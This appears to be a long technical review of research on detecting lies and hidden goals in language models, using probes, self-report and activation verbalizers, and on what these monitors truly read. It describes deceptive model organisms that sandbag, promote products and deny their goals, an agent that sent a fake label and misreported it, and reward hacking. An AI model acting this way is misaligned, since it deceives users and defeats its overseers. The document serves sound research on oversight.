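In the XOR example, a reply is a lie when $a$, whether X is true, differs from $b$, whether the reply asserts X. For a contextual falsehood, the transcript contains both. For an introspective falsehood, the transcript still contains $b$, but $a$ now represents whether the subject model believes X, which depends on the model's weights.

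Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The transcript contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result. Only this kind makes a falsehood contextual.
- The model asserts it once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

Widely known facts are an intermediate case, because anyone can guess that a capable model believes them. Hollinsworth and colleagues call falsehoods about such facts *pseudo-contextual*.

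When two models believe different things, the same transcript can be a lie from one and honest from the other. A detector that sees only the text must give both copies the same score. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so the detector scores exactly 0.5, no better than chance. A probe that scores higher must be using something in the activations that isn't in the text.

### Four controls

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a probe is reading the model or its text.

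| Control | What it excludes if the probe passes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only baseline, which sees the transcript but no activations | Cues that this baseline can find | Cues that a better reader of the text would find |
| Removing the telling passages | Reliance on those passages | Evidence elsewhere in the text |
| Another model's activations on the same text | Cues that the other model's activations carry equally well | The other model may represent the text less clearly |
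| Identical text that is a lie from one model and honest from another | Any cue in the text | A difference between the models that has nothing to do with lying |

*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with text-only baselines. The probes predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On ordinary test queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time. Three text classifiers, based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence vectors from a separate neural network, were right 83% to 86% of the time. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes scored 60% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. The probes had evidently learned more than the cues these classifiers relied on. But the query contained everything needed for the answer, so a language model reading it might have done as well as the probes.

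In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents everyday tasks under various kinds of pressure. One agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. To look for such deception, the researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. A probe that succeeds here has found evidence of deception in the transcript, because GLM-4.7-Flash did not write the agents' messages. If a probe on the agent's own activations did no better, its success would give little reason to think the agent knew it was deceiving anyone.

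The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studies the effects of training by feeding identical completions, token for token, to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. Any difference in activations must therefore come from the weights. The same design could test a lie detector if the training had turned an honest statement into a lie.

### Removing the evidence

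*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests linear probes for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out textual evidence of the behavior, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The paper notes that such filtering is already standard for evaluating monitors that read a model's output. Comparing a probe tested on unfiltered text with a monitor tested on filtered text therefore favors the probe.

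A drop in the probe's performance after filtering doesn't prove that it was only reading text. If a researcher deletes an instruction to sandbag and runs the transcript again, the subject model processes the wrong answer without the instruction that explains it. Its activations may then contain no sign of deliberate underperformance, in which case the filtering has removed what the probe was supposed to detect. If the researcher instead keeps the text and ignores the activations at those tokens, the activations at later tokens may still carry the same information through attention, so some of the leak may remain.

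Researchers can avoid this by using *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a known trait. The behavior is then in the weights, and no passage needs to mention it. On organisms whose outputs never described the behavior, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, the latter close to guessing. In the unfiltered tests, they reached 0.74 and 0.89.

All of these probes were linear, so a more flexible one might have found a signal that they missed. Or the organisms may have had no signal to find, because a model can learn to behave in a certain way without representing that it does so.

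### Organisms with verified beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues found this problem in seven families of existing model organisms, which showed little evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new organisms, covering seven hidden behaviors on two 27-billion-parameter models. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman or a man, for example, while others invent academic citations. All deny the behavior when asked.

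To train each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behavior and collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another language model lightly edited the answers, and the researchers kept only examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then trained the subject model on these examples without the prompt.

Such reasoning might be a learned reflex, so they also tested some of the organisms on tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For instance, when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence, one organism chose feminine word endings because it took the user to be a woman. The organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their belief about the user's gender in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for an earlier organism with a similar secret. The organisms trained to underperform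 at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

The table gives median results for three detectors on these organisms and on the same base models with a system prompt instructing them to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
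| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training might have caused these drops, or this kind of secret might be harder to detect. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the system prompts about the user's gender without any further training. The 2025 probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did poorly, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its drop on the trained versions seems to come from the training.

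The prompted version also states the secret in the context, so the denial contradicts the context. The "did you lie?" probe thus worked well when the text contained the answer and worse when only the weights did. One would expect this result if the probe mostly reads text, but also if training had instilled a weaker belief than a prompt does.

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this score is partly an artefact, because they selected organisms whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. Any method of verification has this problem to some extent. Researchers who prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says have already detected a lie, so they can build tests only from lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence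 claims about what a model believes.

### One denial, two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using some of the same organisms. They took the seven based on Qwen3.6-27B and added the Bird Labs model. They removed the written reasoning before running their probes, so the hidden goal did not appear in the text. To see what their comparisons show, consider two of the organisms and two denials:

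| | Denies promoting Bird Labs | Denies assuming the user's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Organism that promotes Bird Labs | lie | honest |
| Organism that assumes the user's gender | honest | lie |

As in the XOR pattern, neither the organism's identity nor the question's subject is enough by itself to tell whether a denial is a lie.

One of their tests compares denials within a column. Two organisms deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them has, and the transformer probe separates the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The paper describes the transcripts as "structurally identical", so the text should contain few clues, though the transcripts need not match word for word. However, a detector that only recognised which organism it was reading would score perfectly in a single column. Training changes an organism's activations in many ways, and one of those changes could happen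 to raise all of that organism's scores. If a separate probe scored each organism, as in the team's other hidden-goal tests, a difference between the probes could have the same effect.

Their larger test compares denials within a row. For each organism, they scored denials of its own goal against honest denials of the other organisms' goals. Every denial in a row comes from the same model and is scored by the same probe, so an overall shift in the scores doesn't affect the comparison. The text still differs, because the questions are about different subjects. The table gives the AUROC for a linear probe averaged over six layers, for the transformer probe and for the *self-report baseline*, which uses the probability the model assigns to admitting the lie.

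| Hidden behavior | Linear probe | Transformer probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
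| Underperforms at maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

A probe might give high scores to questions on certain subjects, whether or not the answer is a lie. Scoring one subject high would raise one organism's result but lower the others', because the same questions serve as honest examples for them. If each goal contributed equally, a probe that reacted only to the subject would average 0.5 across the goals. The transformer probe averages 0.87 (counting the two gender organisms as one goal), so the subject of the question can't explain most of its success.

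Two other explanations remain. A lying model might word its denials differently from an honest one, and the probe might be detecting that difference. A text-only classifier trained on the denials could test this. Each organism had also practised denying its own goal during training, so the probe might detect some trace of that practice instead of a lie.

### A goal that depends on the customer

The Bird Labs model allows a stricter test, because its goal is active only for enterprise customers. The researchers never showed it the goal, but trained it to imitate a copy of the model that had the goal in its system prompt. On new questions about computing hardware, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and to free-tier users in none.

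The same probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise users and 0.745 for free-tier users. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest enterprise answers, it caught 94% of the enterprise lies and flagged 2% of the free-tier denials.

The weights and the probe are the same in both tiers, so neither can explain the difference. The word "enterprise" can't explain it by itself either, because if it raised all scores equally, lies and honest denials to enterprise users would both score higher and the AUROC would stay the same. The probe has to respond to the combination of an enterprise customer and a question about the Bird Labs goal. Nothing in the transcript connects the two, and the probe's training data did not include this model's denials. As in the password example, the connection must come from the subject model's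 weights.

This is good evidence that the probe has access to something the subject model learned, but it doesn't show that the model represented its denial as a lie. The activations might indicate only that the goal is active, leaving the probe to compare that goal with the denial.

The free-tier AUROC of 0.745 also needs an explanation, because it is well above chance even though these denials were honest. The subject of the questions may have raised the scores, or the model may have retained some trace of the goal.

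### Other introspective tests

In the multiple-choice test, a hint pushes the model to abandon the answer it gives in a neutral setting. Both the honest and the deceptive transcripts contain a hint, so a probe can't identify the lie just by detecting a hint. On one question about the Stone Age, Qwen3.5-397B had answered C ten times out of ten. After a hint that the answer was D, it argued for D and then, in a reply the researchers filled in, claimed that it would have given the same answer without the hint. The transformer probe scored this transcript higher than all 197 honest transcripts for that model.

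A person who knows the right answer could catch this lie from the transcript alone. The probes have at most about 13 million parameters, far too few to hold much general knowledge, so they probably got the right answers from the subject model. The two designs that read several tokens and layers together consistently beat the simpler ones here. On the hidden goals, by contrast, all four designs had a median AUROC between 0.89 and 0.91.

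The test also shows how reasoning can leak the label. Detection improved on Kimi K3 and the three Nemotron-3 models when the transcript included the model's reasoning. That reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of deceptive transcripts but only 60% to 74% of honest ones, so some of the improvement may have come from the text.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share the censorship, had labeled the answers by reading them, so any reader with the right knowledge could find the evidence in the text. The test imitates a situation in which only censored models are available as monitors. It can't rule out that a probe recognizes the style of official statements, or establish that the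 models privately believe something else.

### The organism that the probes missed

The maths organism answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish. The probes could barely identify its denials; the transformer probe's AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it out of context. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it is *trained* to underperform, whereas the gender organisms write that they *know* the user's gender. This organism was also the hardest for a language model trained to interpret activations, which had an AUROC of 0.80 on it.

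To test the explanation, the researchers put an example of the hidden behavior before the question about it. The model first answered a maths question and then denied underperforming. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which they take as a sign that the example made the model aware of its goal.

The example also puts evidence of the lie into the transcript. A capable reader could notice a wrong answer to a maths question followed by a denial of underperforming. The denial is now partly contextual, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model's belief changed or the text became more revealing. Running the same transcripts through the original model would help to distinguish these explanations. If a probe did equally well on the original model's activations, the text would be enough to explain the improvement.

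### Asking the subject model

The self-report baseline uses the same question as the probe, "Did you respond truthfully?", and takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

Self-report can work even if the model answers "Yes" every time, because it may still give "No" a somewhat higher probability after a lie. Across the eight organisms, the median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the transformer probe. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the median share of lies caught was 39% for self-report and 40% for the probe.

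Training a probe on a large collection of transcripts worked about as well as reading two probabilities, which is disappointing for detection but encouraging for attribution. The self-report score comes from the subject model's own output, without a trained reader, so any comparison behind it took place in the subject model. The question may have prompted that comparison, so the score does not show that it happened beforehand.

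The medians are similar, but the results differ widely between organisms. At the same false-positive rate, self-report caught 74% of lies and the probe caught 48% for the organism that assumes the user is a woman. For the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, self-report caught 7% and the probe 42%. Each method evidently misses information that the other can use. A model that learned to give "No" a low probability after every lie would defeat the baseline but might not defeat a probe.

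### Why the two studies disagree

On the seven organisms the two studies share, Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, although their figure also includes versions based on Qwen 3.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues' transformer probe reached 0.94 in their comparison.

This comparison leaves the written reasoning in the transcript, and both studies kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so the text itself exposed the lie. In the table above, the probes had no access to the reasoning, yet the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90, so the written reasoning can't explain most of the gap.

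Training data is a more likely explanation. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on one kind of lie, about which country a famous city is in, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 families of data. Capacity may also have contributed. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried single-layer linear probes on the denials themselves, with the reasoning left in, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. But when they removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the linear probe averaged over six layers had a median of 0.89 on the seven shared organisms, almost the same as the transformer. The studies also used different questions and honest examples, and nobody has separated the effects of all these choices.

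On the maths organism, the newer probe did no better than the old one. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with about 0.74.

### Do models know when they are reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, such as copying a stored answer or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports such behavior in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. According to Goodfire, probes for this direction generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

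To check what the direction means, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One describes manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These are good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a metric, rather than an accidental feature of the code used to find it.

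But the texts describe cheating by somebody else, and the subject model is only reading them. The direction may therefore respond the same way to a transcript of the model's own hack as to a description of anyone's. In that case, the model "knows" in the sense that it recognises reward hacking when it processes an example, which is weaker than knowing that it is the one cheating. Goodfire puts the word in quotation marks in the body of the article, though not in the title.

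Catching hacks that a chain-of-thought monitor misses doesn't prove that a probe reads the model rather than its text, either. The code or tool calls may reveal the hack even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, and a different text monitor might detect it.

The stronger claim would need support from a test that holds the text fixed. Researchers could replay one model's hacks through a second model and compare the signals. They could also look for cases where the same action is a hack for one model and an honest mistake for another, for example because only the first had information that the test was flawed. A signal that appeared only in the model with that information would be hard to explain by the text alone. Timing would also matter, since a signal that appears before the model has written any of the hack can't be a response to the finished code.

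### Better detection on larger models

Both lie-detection studies found that detectors work better on more capable subject models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a general measure of capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Hollinsworth and colleagues found much lower scores on the smallest model of each family. On the political questions, for example, their probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a model with 2 billion parameters and at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more.

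One possible reason is that larger models represent their own lies more clearly. But larger models also understand text better, and any fact about a transcript, including an instruction to lie, may be easier to extract from their activations. The labels may also be more accurate for larger models, which know more facts and follow instructions more reliably. All of these would improve detection, but only clearer representations of the model's own lies would strengthen the case for attribution.

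Researchers could separate the first two by running the same transcripts through models of several sizes. Suppose a large model only reads a small model's transcripts. If a probe on the large model detected the small model's lies better than a probe on the small model did, the advantage would come from reading comprehension. The most informative tests would use lies that the transcript doesn't reveal. But the hidden-goal organisms in both studies all have 27 billion parameters, so researchers can't use them to test whether detection of such lies improves with size.

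## Monitors that are themselves language models

A probe scores one property, which researchers must choose before training the probe. A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes the subject model's activations as input and describes them in words. An auditor can ask it an open question, such as what the subject model is hiding, or read its descriptions without a question in mind. Its output is harder to attribute to the subject model than a probe's score, because a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything.

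### From activations to sentences

To build a verbalizer, researchers take a language model, put an activation from the subject model where the vector of an input token would normally go, and surround it with an ordinary prompt. The verbalizer then continues the text as usual. It is generally a copy of the subject model, often with further training. There are four main methods:

| Method | What goes in | What researchers train | What comes out |
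|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One token's activation and a prompt | Nothing, if the verbalizer is a copy of the subject model | A completion of the prompt |
| LatentQA tuning | Every token's activation at one layer, and a question | The verbalizer, on questions about activations | An answer |
| Activation oracle | Activations from one or more tokens, and a question | The verbalizer, on a wider mixture of tasks | An answer |
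| Natural language autoencoder | One token's activation | A verbalizer, and a second model that turns its text back into an activation | A description, with no question asked |

With Patchscopes, a researcher might write a prompt such as "The name of the city is", insert the activation and see which name the verbalizer adds. If the two models belong to different families, the researcher must first train a simple map from one model's activations to the other's.

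LatentQA is a dataset by Pan and colleagues. In a typical example, the subject model is instructed to act like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about how the subject model will behave. A language model with access to the instruction supplies the correct answers.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025. According to Anthropic, the oracles are trained on the LatentQA questions, seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and a task in which the oracle receives an activation and predicts the text just before or just after the activation's token. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can produce any number of examples, but it also trains the oracle to recover the surrounding text.

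The newest method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two models together. A verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor $R$ has to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

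and the researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training takes place in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets. The researchers train $V$ to produce the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and $R$ to produce the activation from the summary. This typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
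2. $V$ writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning favors the ones from which $R$ recovers the activation best, while $R$ keeps learning from the new descriptions. By the end, the pair explains 60% to 80% of the variance.

Without the first stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. But Opus wrote the summaries for that stage in response to a prompt about what a language model reading the snippet must be "thinking about", so the verbalizer learned its style of description from another model's guesses about what goes on inside a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

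### Two ways to answer without reading the model's conclusions

A verbalizer has the capacity of a full language model and everything it learned in pretraining, so it can give a correct answer that the subject model never computed.

One way is *text inversion*, which is recovering the input text from the activations and answering from it. The other is to combine clues that the subject model has not combined. Anthropic gives the example of a subject model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics might infer this itself or, in the worst case, guess.

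*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far these possibilities explain the success of Patchscopes and LatentQA tuning. The paper calls information *privileged* if an auditor can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer that conveys only the input text does little to help an auditor understand the model, since the auditor already has that text.

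Li and colleagues' first test used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. In one task, the subject model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The other five tasks ask for the country a food comes from, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation a star belongs to. For comparison, they gave the original text and the question to the same language model without any activations. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

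| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

The tie on Llama doesn't prove that the verbalizer was working from the text. The subject model, the verbalizer and the text-only model all started as the same model, so they encode much the same facts about currencies and athletes. A verbalizer that faithfully reported the facts encoded in the subject model would also score about 0.64. The benchmark can't distinguish the two cases, so a high score on it is not evidence of privileged information.

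Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion was feasible. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text.

| Question | Verbalizer reading layer 15 | Llama reading the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.78 | 0.82 |
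| A food's country | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On four of the six tasks, answering from reconstructed text worked at least as well as using the verbalizer. The verbalizer did better on the two tasks about athletes. The activations might have helped there, but the scoring might also explain the gap, because an ordinary model tends to give wordier replies and Li and colleagues counted only answers that appeared in the first 20 tokens.

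### People who exist only in one model's memory

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people and interviews with them. This dataset, *PersonaQA*, gives each person a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. It works like the password example because nobody can infer an invented person's favorite drink from the name.

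That is true only if the name gives no hint, so they made three versions. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. In the second, they shuffled the same attributes among the people. In the third, the attributes were invented too. They later made a larger set of the third kind, with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, and varied which of the two models had learned it. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six attributes, with Llama as both subject model and verbalizer.

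| Who has learned about the people | Attributes | Patchscopes | LatentQA tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model only | Fit the name | 0.00–0.42 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Subject model only | Shuffled | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.08 |
| Subject model only | Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | Invented, at most ten values | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Verbalizer only | Invented, at most ten values | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

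The tuned verbalizer gave the right country for 72% of the people when countries fitted names, but for only 3% after shuffling. A verbalizer reading the subject model's memory should have done about equally well in both cases, provided the subject model had learned both sets of biographies. When Li and colleagues scored the answers about the shuffled people against the original attributes, accuracy went up, so the verbalizer was evidently relying on the names.

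In the last row, the subject model has no information about the people, so a verbalizer that reads it faithfully should score zero. Instead, the verbalizers answered from their own training. Averaged over the six attributes, the tuned verbalizer scored 0.24 when both models had information about the people and 0.27 when only the verbalizer did, while Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37. These scores show no sign that the subject model's information helped, though the comparison is rough because the two tests may have covered different people.

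Guessing explains some of these scores. A verbalizer that has memorised the list of at most ten values and guesses evenly among them will be right at least 10% of the time on average, and Patchscopes can guess once per layer. But even a lucky guess from the list shows that the verbalizer used its own knowledge, because the subject model had never seen the invented values.

The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence than they look. To score above zero, a verbalizer would have had to spell out an invented word it had never seen, which may be difficult even if the activation identifies the word. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its attributes are real. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. Li and colleagues read only the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers in the main tests, and a model may recall a fact about a person in a later layer. A linear probe on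 the larger set, trained on some of the people and tested on others, scored between 0.18 and 0.38, about the same as the verbalizers.

Li and colleagues also tried to read Llama's activations with a verbalizer based on Ministral. After LatentQA tuning, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six benchmark tasks, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a verbalizer based on Llama. An auditor might want a verbalizer from another model family because it would share less knowledge with the subject model, but these results suggest it would read activations poorly.

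### Secrets that fine-tuning puts into a model

Activation oracles have passed some tests of the kind that PersonaQA's verbalizers failed. In one, named after the game Taboo, researchers fine-tune a subject model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle receives activations from the token that opens the model's reply, along with the question "What is the secret word?" The oracle was trained using only the subject model from before fine-tuning, so it has never learned the word. Unless earlier hints in the conversation give the word away, a correct answer has to come from the subject model.

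Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such audits. They did worse on the fourth, where ordinary prompting could already get the subject model to reveal its secret.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that a single answer about the secret word was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An auditor can therefore get more reliable answers on fewer cases without retraining anything. However, agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because a verbalizer with a strong prior can make the same wrong guess ten times.

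Another of the four audits is similar to the identical-text tests for probes. It examined a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data. The researchers ran the same prompt through the fine-tuned and original models, subtracted one activation from the other and asked the oracle about the difference. Because both models read the same words, subtraction should remove much of the information about the text in the activations, and what remains reflects the change in the weights. The researchers counted an answer as good if it identified the topic of the fine-tuning data.

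These results show that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, which PersonaQA left in doubt. The results may differ because the information is more prominent here. A model trained to hint at one common English word probably represents that word in most of its replies, whereas a fact about one person among many may become active only when it is relevant. Another possible reason is that the oracles had more varied training than Li and colleagues' verbalizers. Neither explanation makes an individual answer trustworthy, because oracles can also invent secrets.

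### What reconstruction does and doesn't guarantee

Natural language autoencoders have a different training objective. The verbalizer receives neither the right answer nor a question that might suggest one. It succeeds only if its description helps the reconstructor recover the activation, so a description unrelated to the activation should be useless.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that the verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions, since it reads a single activation and not the whole context. But they acknowledge that it could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes".

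Reconstruction error can't rule out that the verbalizer made a comparison itself, as the XOR example shows. Suppose the activation holds only $a$ (the document says X) and $b$ (the reply says X), and the subject model hasn't compared them. If the verbalizer writes that the document says X and the reply contradicts it, the reconstructor gets $a$ and the disagreement $d$, and can compute $b$ from them. This description is as useful for reconstruction as one that states $a$ and $b$ separately, so training doesn't penalise the verbalizer for making the comparison.

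The training objective also permits text inversion. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one that the activation came from. If a description repeated the input, the reconstructor could process it much as the subject model had and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this by keeping descriptions under 500 tokens and taking activations from longer texts, but they still find that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word.

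The two models could also succeed by using a hidden code. The verbalizer could pack information into its choice of words or the order of its points, so that the description would mean something different to the reconstructor than to a person. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

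### Documented errors

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions' claims about the input against the input. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the topic but wrongly reported that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims usually had some connection to the text.

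True claims are also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

The claims discussed so far are about the text, so anyone can check them against it. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and there is nothing to check those against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even an implausible description can't simply be called false. If a verbalizer says that a baking recipe is about dogs, it is probably wrong about the model's computation, but nobody can rule out that it is right.

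Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for independent evidence. In one case, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had to report the tool's result, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

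In another case, an early version of the same model answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A person reading only the transcript would have had little reason to look for such data.

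### Detecting that a model suspects a test

The same team used the method to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the method's description of any token indicated a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, they flagged more than 5% of the transcripts. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

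A reader of the text might also recognise many of these tests. Some descriptions name the benchmark a question comes from, which a reader could identify from the format alone. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets. But the rewriting changed both the text and whatever the model believed, so this result doesn't show which change caused the drops.

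As a further check, the researchers computed the difference between the model's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the activations as the model responded raised the flagged share on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. The verbalizer therefore responds to a signal in the activations that accompanies the idea of a test. The check doesn't show that this signal is a belief about the model's own situation, since text about tests in general might also produce it.

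The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a test that gives a model the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated suspicion. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even tokens next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

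### An audit in which the verbalizer shares the secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether verbalizers help an AI agent find a hidden goal. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it did so. The auditing agent succeeded if it found that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors.

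Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behavior labeled as a known reward-model bias. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a fixed list of features, found individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

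But the researchers had built this verbalizer from the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents. The activation might have indicated only chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer might have supplied the explanation from what it had learned about the study. PersonaQA shows that this can happen.

Another autoencoder, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through the same model, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This is evidence against the verbalizer supplying the connection from memory, since we would expect it to do so at the later layer too. An earlier study of this model also found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer and not at later ones. However, each layer had its own autoencoder, so differences in training could still have contributed to the result.

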